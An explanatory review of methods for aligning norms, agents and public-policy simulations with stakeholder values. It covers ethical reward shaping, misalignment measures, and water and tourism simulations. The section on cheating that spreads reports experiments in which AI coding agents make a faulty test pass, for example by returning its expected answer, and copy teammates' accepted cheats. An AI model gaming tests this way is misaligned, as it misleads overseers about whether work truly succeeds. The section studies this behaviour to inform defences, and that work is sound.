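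They therefore prefer a qualitative method, which ranks norms by the most preferred values they promote and then ranks sets of norms in a similar way. It uses no numbers, so the decision-maker also does not have to invent degrees of promotion. But it has the opposite weakness, which is that a norm that barely helps the top value can rank above one that greatly helps all the others. The top value then has much the same role as the dictator in Arrow's theorem. This may be acceptable for a hospital that puts survival first, but it seems too rigid for most decisions about traffic.

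### What each method needs beforehand

| | Montes and Sierra | Serramia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The designer supplies | A simulation of the system, norms with adjustable numbers, and a satisfaction function for each value | Candidate norms, a list of clashes between them, judgements of actions, and a ranking of values |
| Participants' behaviour | Simulated | Left out |
| Norms in combination | Scored together | Scored separately and added up |
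| The result | A number for each setting | A yes or no for each norm |

The speed limit and the cameras illustrate the second-to-last difference. Serramia and colleagues' method would add 0.1 and 0 and might well leave the cameras out. A simulation would produce the 0.7, but only if the simulated drivers react to cameras as real drivers do.

Montes and Sierra object that Serramia and colleagues take as given how far each norm supports a value, instead of working it out from the norm's effects. The objection is fair, but a simulation also relies on assumptions about effects, and these are harder to inspect than a table of judgements. When nobody has a credible model of the participants, it may be more honest to use a table that everyone can read and dispute. A city could also combine the methods by choosing the kinds of rules from a list and then using simulation to set the tolls and fines.

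### Rules in plain language, and values that change

Recent work has moved away from norms that consist of a few numbers. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a search over "constitutions" for societies of agents that run on large language models. A constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language, each with a name, some guidance and a priority level. If several rules apply, the agents follow the one with the highest priority. The search aims to find constitutions that lead agents to make progress together and avoid destructive behaviour, even when they compete.

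This greatly widens the range of rules a computer can search, because it can include rules with no parameter to tune, such as "help a neighbour who is short of food". But the effect of such a rule depends on how a language model interprets it. If a participant switches to another model, the same constitution may produce different transitions and therefore a different degree of alignment. Another limitation is that the goal of the search is a well-functioning society, which may differ from what its stakeholders value.

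*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) treats norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives to pursue. Conduct can serve a value to different degrees, so it has to be scored or ranked against that value. Because people may comply with norms that fail to promote the values behind them, regulators have to keep assessing whether the norms are adequate.

Ajmeri and colleagues would like to run such an assessment continuously. They imagine indices that track misalignment in a working system, both for single participants and for groups, and show whether it is growing, steady or swinging back and forth. When an index shows lasting misalignment, the organisation would identify the norms responsible, search for revisions, let those affected deliberate and then adopt one. The degree of alignment could help with the search for revisions, but it is less suited to monitoring because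 it requires a set of possible paths, and a working system provides only the path that happened.

They also point out that a norm can change what people value. All the formulas above keep preferences fixed while the norm varies. Suppose residents care more about quiet after a year without through traffic. The closure might then score 0.3 by their old preferences and 0.6 by their new ones. Ajmeri and colleagues want to find the thresholds at which norms cause lasting changes in values, and those at which changed values force an organisation to revise its norms. Until someone can estimate these thresholds, a city that scores a closure should at least record when it asked residents what they value.

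## Values inside artificial agents, and whether aligned agents make an aligned system

Rules steer participants from outside, but a city that programs its own buses can also build values into the buses' decisions. Noriega and Plaza assume that designers will do both. Even if every agent in a system is well designed, the system may still serve its stakeholders badly. The 82-minute morning is evidence of this, since each self-driving car did just what its passenger wanted. But those cars pursued only their passengers' convenience, and agents with better values might do better.

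### Fixed, learned and reasoned behaviour

The simplest method is to fix part of an agent's behaviour in advance. For example, a programmer can stop a bus from entering a school street between eight and nine, even if its route planner selects that street. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier designs in which programmers limited the available actions or labelled options with values. Such limits are easy to inspect, but they don't adapt, so the bus will keep avoiding the street even if the school moves.

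An agent can also learn its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it tries out actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually favours those that bring more total reward. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), most work of this kind has the agent maximise an ordinary reward under ethical constraints. One example is a program that plays Pac-Man well without eating ghosts. It is "ethical" only because its designers decided that eating ghosts is wrong. Learning from human behaviour avoids that decision, but people's habits aren't always ethical.

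*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a framework by Chaput that adds symbolic reasoning to reinforcement learning. The framework sorts ethical dilemmas into categories and prompts the user when it encounters an unknown category.

Montes and colleagues want agents to do more of the reasoning themselves. A human gives the agent a goal that expresses a value in one context, such as a low Gini index for economic equality, and an aspiration level that reflects how much the value matters. The agent then uses formal analysis or simulation to work out how much a norm would help meet the goal. Agents with different goals could negotiate or vote on the norms they share, and an agent could also judge when to break one. This approach would suit a system whose rules need frequent revision. However, the proposal has no implementation, and an agent that breaks a speed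 limit because it predicts no harm could cause harm if its prediction is wrong.

### Making the ethical choice pay

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of a method that aims to guarantee that an agent has an incentive to behave ethically. The designer changes the agent's rewards until the ethical behaviour also earns the most reward. The basic version handles one agent and one value.

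The method first defines the value as a set of norms and a function that rates actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The two must be consistent, so a prohibited action must be rated negatively and an obligatory action must not be. In this method's version of the rubbish example, an agent on its way to work can throw the rubbish aside and risk hitting a passer-by, or take it to a bin, which takes time. Under civility, hitting the passer-by is prohibited and using the bin is praiseworthy.

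The next step turns the value into an ethical reward. Each broken norm subtracts 1 point, and each praiseworthy action adds points equal to its positive judgement. Actions that are blameworthy but permitted earn nothing. Behaviour counts as ethical if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as possible. The value includes judgements of actions as well as norms to allow for good deeds that nobody is obliged to do, but this definition of ethical behaviour requires the agent to do those too.

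Finally, the designer adds the ethical reward $R_v$ to the agent's own reward $R_0$, with a weight $w$:

$$R = R_0 + w\,R_v.$$

Suppose a bus receives a reward of 5 for taking the ring road, which is the ethical choice, and 8 for taking a forbidden short cut, which carries an ethical penalty of 1. If the penalty is multiplied by a weight $w$, the ring road scores higher when $5 > 8 - w$, so the weight must exceed 3. At exactly 3, the two routes score equally.

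With more options, the weight has to be large enough for all of them.

| Option | Own reward | Ethical reward | Ring road wins if the weight exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 5 | 0 | |
| Short cut | 8 | −1 | 3 |
| Short cut that breaks two norms | 10 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Side street where the bus breaks a norm one time in ten | 6 | −0.1 | 10 |

The side street determines the weight, even though it isn't the worst offence. It is hardly ever a problem and incurs almost no penalty, but it is slightly more profitable than the ring road, so only a weight above 10 rules it out. The method finds this weight without checking every possible behaviour. It first computes the behaviours that are best for at least one weight, then compares only the two with the highest ethical rewards.

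In the rubbish example, three behaviours remain after that first step. The agent can ignore civility, use the bin only when throwing the rubbish aside would hit someone, or always use the bin. Always using the bin earns 0.59 for the agent's own goal and 0.24 in ethical reward, while using it only to avoid hitting someone earns 1.43 and 0.12. The weight on the ethical reward must therefore exceed 0.84/0.12 = 7 for the agent to prefer always using the bin. A standard learning program trained with the new rewards learned to do so, and its results stabilised in fewer than 1,500 practice runs. The published account gives the weight as 0.71, which must be a slip or a change of scale, because 0.71 would be far too low with the stated rewards.

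### What the guarantee covers

The proof assumes that some ethical behaviour exists, so it doesn't cover genuine dilemmas. It also assumes a finite number of situations and actions. Suppose a bus can exceed the speed limit by any amount $x$, gaining $\sqrt{x}$ and incurring an ethical penalty of $x$. If the penalty has weight $w$, the bus's total, $\sqrt{x} - wx$, is highest at $x = 1/(4w^2)$. A weight of 10 reduces speeding to 1/400, but no weight reduces it to zero. To stop speeding altogether, the designer would need a fixed penalty for any speeding.

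The guarantee also applies to the best possible behaviour, which real learners may not quite reach. With a weight of 3.1, the ring road earns 5 and the short cut 4.9, so a program that stops learning slightly too early could end up with either. A larger weight leaves more room for error, but Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* that a very large one can prevent agents from learning their own task. The researchers therefore look for the lowest weight that works.

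The 2026 version covers several values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving vehicle that has to respect safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own objective). The vehicle's behaviour changes with the order of the values. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* explains that the approach requires a complete ranking in which achievement never comes first, and that the agent maximises the top value before it considers the next. The top value is therefore a "dictator" inside the agent too.

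### More than one agent

With several agents, the best behaviour for each may depend on what the others do. An earlier extension of the method looks for rewards that make ethical behaviour best for each agent no matter how the others behave. It applies when only some agents need to act, as when one of many passers-by rescues a drowning person. In the test, agents with unequal abilities gathered apples to survive and could donate them to a shared box or take some from it. They learned when to give and when to take, which offset their unequal abilities enough to keep them alive.

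That extension needs agents that can see the whole state and learn perfectly. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues drop both requirements. They first train the agents to put the ethical reward ahead of their own, which gives a reference for how the group should behave. They then search for a low weight on the ethical reward that still makes agents with the combined reward behave like the reference group. This worked in a version of the apple game with more than $10^{64}$ states, far too many for the exact method.

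The guarantee is weaker at the larger scale because the definition only requires the new rewards to make the ethical outcome one of the Nash equilibria, and there may be others. For example, if two agents each find it worthwhile to donate only when the other does, they may settle on the equilibrium in which neither donates.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want their environments to work for agents that other people build, whatever learning algorithm those agents use. This requires the other builders to train their agents on the designer's rewards. A car maker has no obligation to do that, and will probably train its cars on what its customers pay for. Because a designer can set rewards only for the agents it builds, the city can turn the ethical penalty into a fine for everyone else, which makes it an ordinary norm. To deter a driver who gains 3 from the short cut, the fine must exceed 3, or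 6 if the cameras catch only half the offenders. The city knows the gain for its own buses, but has to guess it for everyone else.

### Measuring conflict in a mixed population

Suppose all car makers did adopt such a method and each car served its owner's values perfectly. The owners would still disagree, and so would their cars. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, define misalignment as the chance that two agents drawn at random hold conflicting goals. If goals are mutually exclusive, $n$ is the number of agents and $n_g$ is the number that hold goal $g$, the formula is

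$$\Pr(\text{conflict})=\frac{\sum_{g<g'} 2\,n_g\,n_{g'}}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if 60% of a large population wants the short cut open and 40% wants it closed, the chance that two randomly drawn agents disagree is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. With the same split, the chance is slightly higher in a smaller population because the same agent can't be drawn twice. It is 4,800/9,900 = 0.485 for 100 agents and 0.53 for ten. The paper gives 0.5 as the upper limit for two evenly held goals, but an evenly split finite population always exceeds it. The chance is 0.505 for 100 agents and 1 for two.

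The full version allows for partial conflict and for differences in how much agents care. It multiplies each pair's conflict, from 0 to 1, by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights for the issue. It does this separately for each "problem area" and then averages the results, so two agents can be allies on one issue and opponents on another.

Kierans and colleagues apply this measure to a shop's recommender system, with the customer, the retailer and the system itself as the three agents. For groceries, where everyone benefits from quick and familiar suggestions, misalignment is 0.09. For household goods, where the system's suggestions lead the customer to make late-night purchases she regrets, it is 0.42. The overall score is 0.26. The researchers chose the underlying numbers themselves, so the example illustrates the measure but provides little evidence about real shops.

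If the shop has 1,000 such customers instead of one, misalignment for household goods falls from 0.42 to about 0.002, even though each customer still has the same conflict with the system. The score falls because almost every random pair now consists of two customers who agree with each other. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores differences in power, which is a serious omission for a platform that deals with millions of people.

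Their other case, a self-driving car that meets an unexpected pedestrian, has eight problem areas, such as hitting the pedestrian, running a red light and blocking the road. The car's weights for these areas come from the penalties in a driving simulator, and the researchers estimated the pedestrian's. In a simulated population of 1,000 cars and pedestrians, misalignment was highest with equal numbers of each, but it stayed low even when the researchers assumed that the two groups' goals conflicted completely. Calculated from the published weights, the peak is about 0.11. It would be about 0.35 for hitting the pedestrian alone, but the average also includes seven areas that pedestrians hardly care about.

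A low score doesn't show that a system works well, either. The measure defines agents with the same goal as never in conflict. All 4,000 drivers in the 82-minute morning want to get to work quickly, so their misalignment is zero, even though they slow each other down. The measure captures how much a population disagrees, which is useful for deciding where negotiation is needed. Whether the system serves its members also depends on the rules and on how the members' actions combine. Montes and Sierra's alignment equilibrium accounts for that interaction, but only for agents whose values stay fixed.

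### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents also learn from each other while a system is running. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether AI agents that follow a rule when working alone still follow it after seeing others break it. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Most ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

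Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing code that singles out particular test inputs. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. It could also cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the test's expected answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

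When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw that a cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

That last comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Some problems lead to more cheating than others, and teams working on those problems were more likely to have a cheat in the record. A later experiment avoids this bias because Vaid set how many accepted cheats each agent saw.

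| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect is still very large. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

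Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid considers two explanations: an accepted cheat may act as permission, and it also shows agents a method that works. The experiments support both. Changing only the label changed how many agents cheated, which points to permission, but even a rejected cheat contains working code that agents can copy.

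Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread.

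Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, and 82% if it was labelled "accepted". Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure honest agents' warnings arrive first.

### What this means for testing agents

A developer who tested gpt-4.1 without any cheats in view would find that it cheats 9% of the time. If 16 such agents work as a team and decide independently, at least one of them will cheat in the first round in about 78% of teams. Once the system accepts that cheat, the rate for the others may be closer to 86%. Accurate tests of individual agents can therefore be a poor guide to how a team of them will behave.

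Testing should therefore include other agents' graded work, as Vaid recommends, and some of that work should be dishonest. It should also use the instructions that agents will get in the real system. For gpt-5.6-luna, much of the increase came from the sentence about acceptance, which a test of a single agent with the real instructions would have revealed. The agents had learned from the system's own check that cheating was rewarded, so the fault lay partly in the governance.

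All the tasks in the experiments were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most cases Vaid planted the first cheat. The results don't show how often such cheats arise in working systems, or whether agents would copy other kinds of misconduct as readily. But one clear case is enough to refute the claim that well-behaved agents always make a well-behaved system.

### Steering values and norms together

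Because agents influence each other and values change, Ajmeri and colleagues propose continually adjusting a system towards "value-norm equilibrium", in which members can act in ways that both serve their values and comply with the norms. Each member is a person or organisation paired with the artificial agent that acts on its behalf. The person or organisation remains accountable for what the agent does.

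A system can be out of equilibrium because its members' values differ, because the norms neglect some members' values, or because people discover what they value only when they have to act. For example, a vaccination requirement may conflict with someone's religious principles, and it may stay in force after the pandemic that justified it.

To correct such mismatches, the proposal would have the organisation revise its norms and its members reflect on their values. An artificial agent could detect when it repeatedly finds no action that satisfies both its values and the norms, then re-examine the order and strength of its values, asking the person it represents when necessary. Ajmeri and colleagues argue that an organisation whose members never reflect may have to respond to every passing demand or make its norms increasingly complicated.

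They also stress the speed of adjustment, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose the speed limit on a street is 40 km/h and residents want 20. Each year the city moves the limit towards what residents want by a fraction $a$ of the gap, and residents' views move towards the limit by a fraction $b$ of the gap. The gap is then multiplied by $1-a-b$ every year. If both fractions are small, it shrinks steadily. If both are 1, the limit and the speed residents want swap every year, so the gap never closes.

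The model also shows that reaching equilibrium isn't enough. With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, the limit and the residents' views meet at 25 km/h. With the fractions reversed, they meet at 35 km/h. Both equilibria take equally long to reach, but in the second the residents do most of the adapting. An organisation could therefore reach equilibrium by waiting until people get used to a bad rule. The risk is greater for artificial agents, because an agent that resolves a conflict by changing its own values may no longer represent the person it acts for.

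In Vaid's networks, cheating became more common because agents copied each other, although nothing was wrong with the rule against it. This also complicates the proposal by Ajmeri and colleagues to treat repeated violations of a norm as a sign that it doesn't fit people's values, and to let members test norms through low-risk violations that they justify. The useful evidence in Vaid's networks came from agents that reported the faulty test. An organisation that relies on AI agents should probably give more weight to such reports than to the number of violations, and keep experimental violations out of the shared record until it has judged them.

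Ajmeri and colleagues present a research agenda and report no experiments. Parts of it have a basis in existing methods for estimating values and revising norms automatically, but the methods for revising norms mostly respond to compliance or effectiveness, not to values. The agenda still lacks a common way to represent norms and values, working versions of its misalignment indices, and estimates of its thresholds. Structured reflection by artificial agents is mostly an idea so far, and nobody has shown that combining the two kinds of adjustment would bring a real system closer to equilibrium.

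## Testing rules by simulation before adopting them

In the 82-minute morning example, a planner can calculate what closing the short cut would do, because every driver wants the fastest route and travel times depend only on the number of cars. Planners can't calculate the effects of most rules this way. If a city wants households to install water-saving devices, the result depends on what each household can afford, what it cares about and what its neighbours do.

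When people's choices depend on what others do, small differences between people can matter a great deal. Suppose a street has 100 households. The first installs a device whatever the others do, the second does so once one other household has one, the third once two others have one, and so on. All 100 end up with a device. Now suppose the second household also waits for two others. The first household installs its device and nobody follows, although 99 of the 100 households are the same as before. A planner who knew only the street's average attitude would expect the same result both times. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in the 1970s.

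An agent-based simulation represents each participant as a small program, lets the programs act and react step by step, and records the overall result. *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem* (Perello-Moragues and Noriega, 2019) proposes simulated public policies as a standard test problem for value alignment, much as chess was for early AI. Policies suit this purpose because values shape both the policymaker's goals and the decisions of the people affected.

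### The policy model and the test cycle

Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, divide a policy simulation into three parts, using household water in a city as their example. The physical model contains natural and technical facts, such as how many litres a shower uses and what a water-saving toilet costs. The institutional model contains rules and conventions, such as how the utility calculates bills and which standards new homes must meet. The third part is a population of simulated households, each with an income, a number of members and a value profile that describes its priorities.

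A simulated household acts only when it has the opportunity, the capability and the motivation. To install a water-saving toilet, it has to know that such toilets exist, have the money and any permission it needs, and want to save water or money. Suppose 80% of households know about the toilets, half can afford them, half want them, and these conditions are independent. Then 20% install one. A subsidy that lets 90% afford them raises the installation rate to 36%. If only 20% of households know about the toilets, the same subsidy raises the rate from 5% to 9%.

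A test begins with the starting conditions, which include the population, the existing rules and assumptions about how the city will change. The designers add a candidate policy, which may combine several governance instruments, and choose indicators and target scores. They run the simulation many times because chance affects who moves in and who copies whom. If the results aren't good enough, they change something and run it again.

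Noriega, Poch and Donaire (2025), in *Sandboxing Sustainable Tourism*, suggest an order for these changes. The designers first adjust the settings of the instruments, such as the size of a subsidy, then the target scores, then the indicators. If these adjustments fail, they try other instruments, and if those fail too, they modify the functions that assess the results. Once a policy is satisfactory, they test it again under other starting conditions, such as faster population growth. If they find faults in the model itself, they repair it and start over.

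### Effectiveness, adequacy and acceptability

The designers assess each policy for effectiveness, adequacy and acceptability. Effectiveness is how well the policy meets the agreed goals. Adequacy concerns the direct and indirect costs of meeting them, including side effects, and helps designers choose between equally effective policies. Acceptability is how each stakeholder judges the results and costs by their own values.

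Noriega and colleagues write the effectiveness of a policy $\Pi$ as

$$\sigma_e(\Pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(s_i,t_i)\,\omega_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the score the policy reaches on value $i$, $t_i$ is the target, and the weights $\omega_i$ add up to 1. They leave the function $G$, which rates the gap between score and target, to the designers. One option is to divide the score by the target and cap the result at 1, so that a 12% cut in water use against a target of 15% counts as 0.8. If this goal has a weight of 0.75 and the policy fully meets a second goal with a weight of 0.25, its effectiveness is 0.85.

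An invented example shows how the three assessments can differ. A city has 10,000 homes, 6,000 of them rented. Water-saving devices cost €60 per home and cut water use by 15%, which is the city's goal. Under a subsidy, the city pays for the devices and spends another €5 per home on paperwork. Under a mandate, the owner of each home pays for the devices and the city spends €10 per home on inspections. The city recovers its spending through an equal charge on every household's water bill. For simplicity, the example assumes that both rules get the devices into every home.

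| | Subsidy | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in water use | 15% | 15% |
| Total cost | €650,000 | €700,000 |
| Initial cost to the city | €650,000 | €100,000 |
| Cost to a tenant | €65 | €10 |
| Cost to an owner who lives in the home | €65 | €70 |
| Cost to a landlord, per home | €0 | €60 |

The rules are equally effective. The subsidy is more adequate if all costs count, because paperwork is cheaper than inspections. An official who counted only what the city spends at first would prefer the mandate, so the designers have to agree on whose costs to include.

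If the stakeholders care only about money, tenants prefer the mandate, while landlords and resident owners prefer the subsidy. Two of the three groups then favor the subsidy, but the 6,000 tenant households probably outnumber the other two groups combined. Values other than money could also change the result. A resident owner saves only €5 under the subsidy, so she may prefer the mandate if she thinks landlords should pay for their own property.

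The table assumes that landlords don't react. If they add the €60 to the rent, a tenant pays €70 under the mandate and prefers the subsidy after all. A simulation could help explore such reactions, but only if its designers let the simulated landlords raise the rent and give them a realistic way of deciding whether to.

### Household water in Barcelona

Perello-Moragues, Poch and colleagues (2021) applied much of this approach in *Modelling Domestic Water Use in Metropolitan Areas Using Socio-Cognitive Agents*. They simulated 300 households in monthly steps over 15 years, running each of three scenarios 30 times. Household sizes came from official statistics for the province of Barcelona, incomes from statistics for Catalonia, and water prices from the local utility. At the start, 80% of the households lived in dense housing without gardens, 15% in blocks with shared gardens, and 5% in low-density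 housing such as detached houses.

The team assumed that a quarter of the households had each of four value profiles.

| Profile | Wants to save | Considers |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Money | Mostly devices |
| Techno-solutionist | Money | Only devices |
| Committed | Water | Devices and habits equally |
| Environmentalist | Water | Only habits |

A household reconsiders its water use only in response to a trigger. A committed household does so when it uses more than 140 litres per person per day, and an environmentalist household when it uses more than 120. The paper gives no source for these thresholds. According to the text, a high bill can also be a trigger, but the formula printed for the two money-saving profiles compares the possible saving with the bill, so the formula probably contains an error.

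The household then picks one use of water at random, such as showering, and considers a device or a habit. A larger saving makes it more likely to go ahead. If it is considering a device, the model also calculates an affordability index:

$$A=100\times\frac{\text{monthly water bill}+\text{cost of the device}}{\text{monthly income}}.$$

The chance that the household can afford the device is $1-A/20$, or zero if $A$ is above 20. If a household has an income of €1,000 a month and a water bill of €25, a €20 shower head gives an $A$ of 4.5 and a chance of 77.5%. A €500 washing machine gives an $A$ of 52.5, so the household can never buy one.

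Households also copy good and bad habits from the households they are linked to. Each has four links on average. The chance of copying a habit is at most 10% per link each month and depends on how similar the two households are. All households except environmentalists can also decide to drop a good habit when their bill or water use is low.

The three scenarios differ in who moves to the city and what water costs.

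| | Baseline | Smaller households | Larger households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Similar to existing households | 1 or 2 members, all environmentalists in dense housing with efficient devices | 5 or 6 members, mixed values, a few efficient devices |
| Water prices | Unchanged | Tripled | Halved |
| Final population | 1,090 | 965 | 1,450 |
| Litres per person per day (average of households) | 128 | 110 | 116 |
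| Total use per month | 3,860 m³ | 3,080 m³ | 4,590 m³ |

Use per person fell in all three scenarios, but total use grew with the population. With smaller households, total use fell at first and rose only towards the end. Small households also lost some of the savings from efficient devices because they run a washing machine or clean a home for fewer people.

The ranking of the scenarios depends on the indicator. The figures of 110 and 116 litres are averages over households, so a person living alone counts as much as a family of six. Dividing total use by the number of people gives about 106 litres in both scenarios, so the apparent advantage of the smaller households disappears.

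The comparison also can't isolate the effect of tripling the price, because the newcomers in that scenario were all environmentalists with efficient devices. At the model's growth rate, they raised the share of environmentalists from a quarter to nearly half. Measuring the price's effect would require a simulation that changed only the price.

The results on household bills may be the most useful to policymakers. Most households paid less than 3% of their income for water, but in every run some paid 5% to 10%. These were often poor households in dense housing that used little water but still had to pay the tariff's fixed and minimum charges. Someone who lives alone on €3,000 a year and uses 120 litres a day has a baseline bill of about €14 a month, or 5.6% of her income, and only about €2.40 of it depends on how much she uses. Saving water would barely lower her bill, so a general price rise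 would hurt her and she could do little to offset it.

This finding bears on acceptability, but the study didn't calculate effectiveness, acceptability or value alignment. It mentions that future experiments could assess all three. Members of the team continued to study water prices in a 2022 article in *Sustainable Cities and Society*, in which Vidal Lamolla, Popartan and colleagues simulated tariffs that depend on when people use water.

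### A design for tourism

The 2025 design by Noriega and colleagues covers a whole tourist destination with 15 types of simulated stakeholders, including five kinds of tourists, four kinds of residents, local and corporate hotel owners, booking intermediaries, municipal services and utility companies. Some, such as the utilities, may appear only as fixed quantities. The designers turn each value into measurable indicators, then look for instruments that would improve those indicators.

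The design gives acceptability a larger role than the Barcelona study did, because each type of stakeholder has its own assessment functions. For instance, a rule that requires three-star hotels to install water-saving devices would please tourists who care about sustainability but lower the owners' return on investment. Corporate owners with little attachment to the place would probably object.

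The paper presents the design as an illustration and reports no simulation runs, so its claim that including values makes predictions more realistic and reliable is untested for this case. The model would also need a great deal of data. The Barcelona team had to assume how values were distributed among four profiles, and a model of a tourist destination would need a credible account of how each type of stakeholder makes decisions.

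### From past behaviour to a new rule

Designers usually check a simulation by calibrating it, which means adjusting it until it reproduces known facts. Perello-Moragues and colleagues compared their baseline with earlier research on Barcelona. In both, people in small households used more water each, and low-density housing used the most. This match is weak evidence about behaviour, because both patterns would appear even if the model were completely wrong about how people respond to prices or neighbours. The first arises because the model counts laundry, dishes and cleaning once per household, and the second because gardens need water.

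A closer fit to past data wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose water has always cost €1 per cubic metre and a household has always used 10 cubic metres a month. In one model, the household uses 10 out of habit, whatever the price. In another, it spends €10 a month on water, whatever that buys. Both fit the past perfectly, but if the price doubles, the first predicts 10 cubic metres and the second predicts 5. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point in 1976 about using past relationships to predict the effects of new policies. To choose between the two models, the city needs evidence from a time or place where the price changed.

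People can also respond in ways that designers didn't think of. In the Barcelona model, households choose from a short list of devices and habits and always pay their bills. They can't campaign against the tariff or move away. Almost nobody in the model bought a new washing machine to save water, but that result depends heavily on the model's rules. The affordability index compares the full price with one month's income, so only households with more than about €2,600 a month could buy one. If some participants are AI agents, designers would also have to allow for cheating that spreads between agents, as it did in Vaid's experiments.

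Some of the model's assumptions affect the results as much as the choice of scenario. Removing imitation from the baseline raised final use from nearly 130 litres per person per day to 140. When simulated households no longer wasted time on areas where they were already efficient, final use was 120. That 20-litre range is wider than the 18-litre gap between the highest and lowest scenarios.

The paper reports no such test for the value profiles. A city could repeat the simulation with, say, 10%, 25% and 50% environmentalists and see whether the same policy still comes out best. If it doesn't, the city should find out what its residents value before it chooses. Perello-Moragues and colleagues call for more sensitivity analysis, and write that such a simulation "does not really predict" but clarifies how a system behaves under different conditions. They also say that their results are more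 credible because they match intuition. This argument is less convincing, because the designers probably relied on the same intuitions when they built the model.

### Designers who choose both the model and the test

Another problem with the tourism paper is that its order of changes lets designers lower a target before they have tried a different instrument. If a subsidy cuts water use by 9% and the target is 15%, the designers first adjust the subsidy. If that doesn't work, they can lower the target to 9%. They can then replace the indicators and even the functions that define success, and with enough of these changes almost any policy can pass.

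Designers can have good reasons to change a target, for example if the simulation shows that it would bankrupt every small hotel. But a reader of the final report should be able to see that they changed it. The designers could record the targets and assessment functions before the first run, publish all later changes, and ask somebody else to test the model on data the designers haven't used.

Acceptability is especially easy to adjust because the designers decide what a simulated hotel owner values. They can make her more willing to accept a rule by giving sustainability more weight in her profile. Noriega and colleagues want real stakeholders to help validate the simulated ones. This would help for groups that have representatives, but tourists and tenants may have none. A city could describe the rule and its predicted costs to the groups it can reach and ask people whether they would accept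 it.

### Language models as simulated people

Large language models offer an alternative to simulated households whose behavior is written by hand. A designer can describe a person and a policy to the model and ask how the person would respond. The response isn't limited to a short list of options, and the model was trained on a lot of writing about how people behave.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites some favourable research, in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, some of them unpublished, often more reliably than human experts did. Such predictions could be good enough for choosing the more promising of two information campaigns, but not for determining whether a campaign will save the 15% a city needs.

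Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether realistic answers are a sign of accurate predictions. They used an experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing attitudes and behaviour on climate change, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three language models received a profile of each participant and predicted belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a pro-environmental action, all on scales of 0 to 100. Li and Ji compared them with two simple regression models that learn from human data.

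| Average error in points | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual responses | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Effects of the interventions | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models were almost as good as the regressions at predicting people's answers, but their errors in predicting the effects of the interventions were twice as large. The models predicted effects hardly any better in countries where their answers were more realistic (rank correlation 0.10). The same pattern appeared in two more experiments with 20,785 participants.

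Choosing the most realistic simulation can increase the error in estimated effects. Li and Ji compared ways of instructing the models on people who had received no intervention, as a city might before trying a new policy. Showing the models similar people's answers produced the most realistic responses, but it increased the error in estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, in one case from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Asking the models to reason from a person's values through beliefs and norms to action reduced the error in eight of the nine, but a designer who looked only at realism wouldn't consistently have chosen that instruction.

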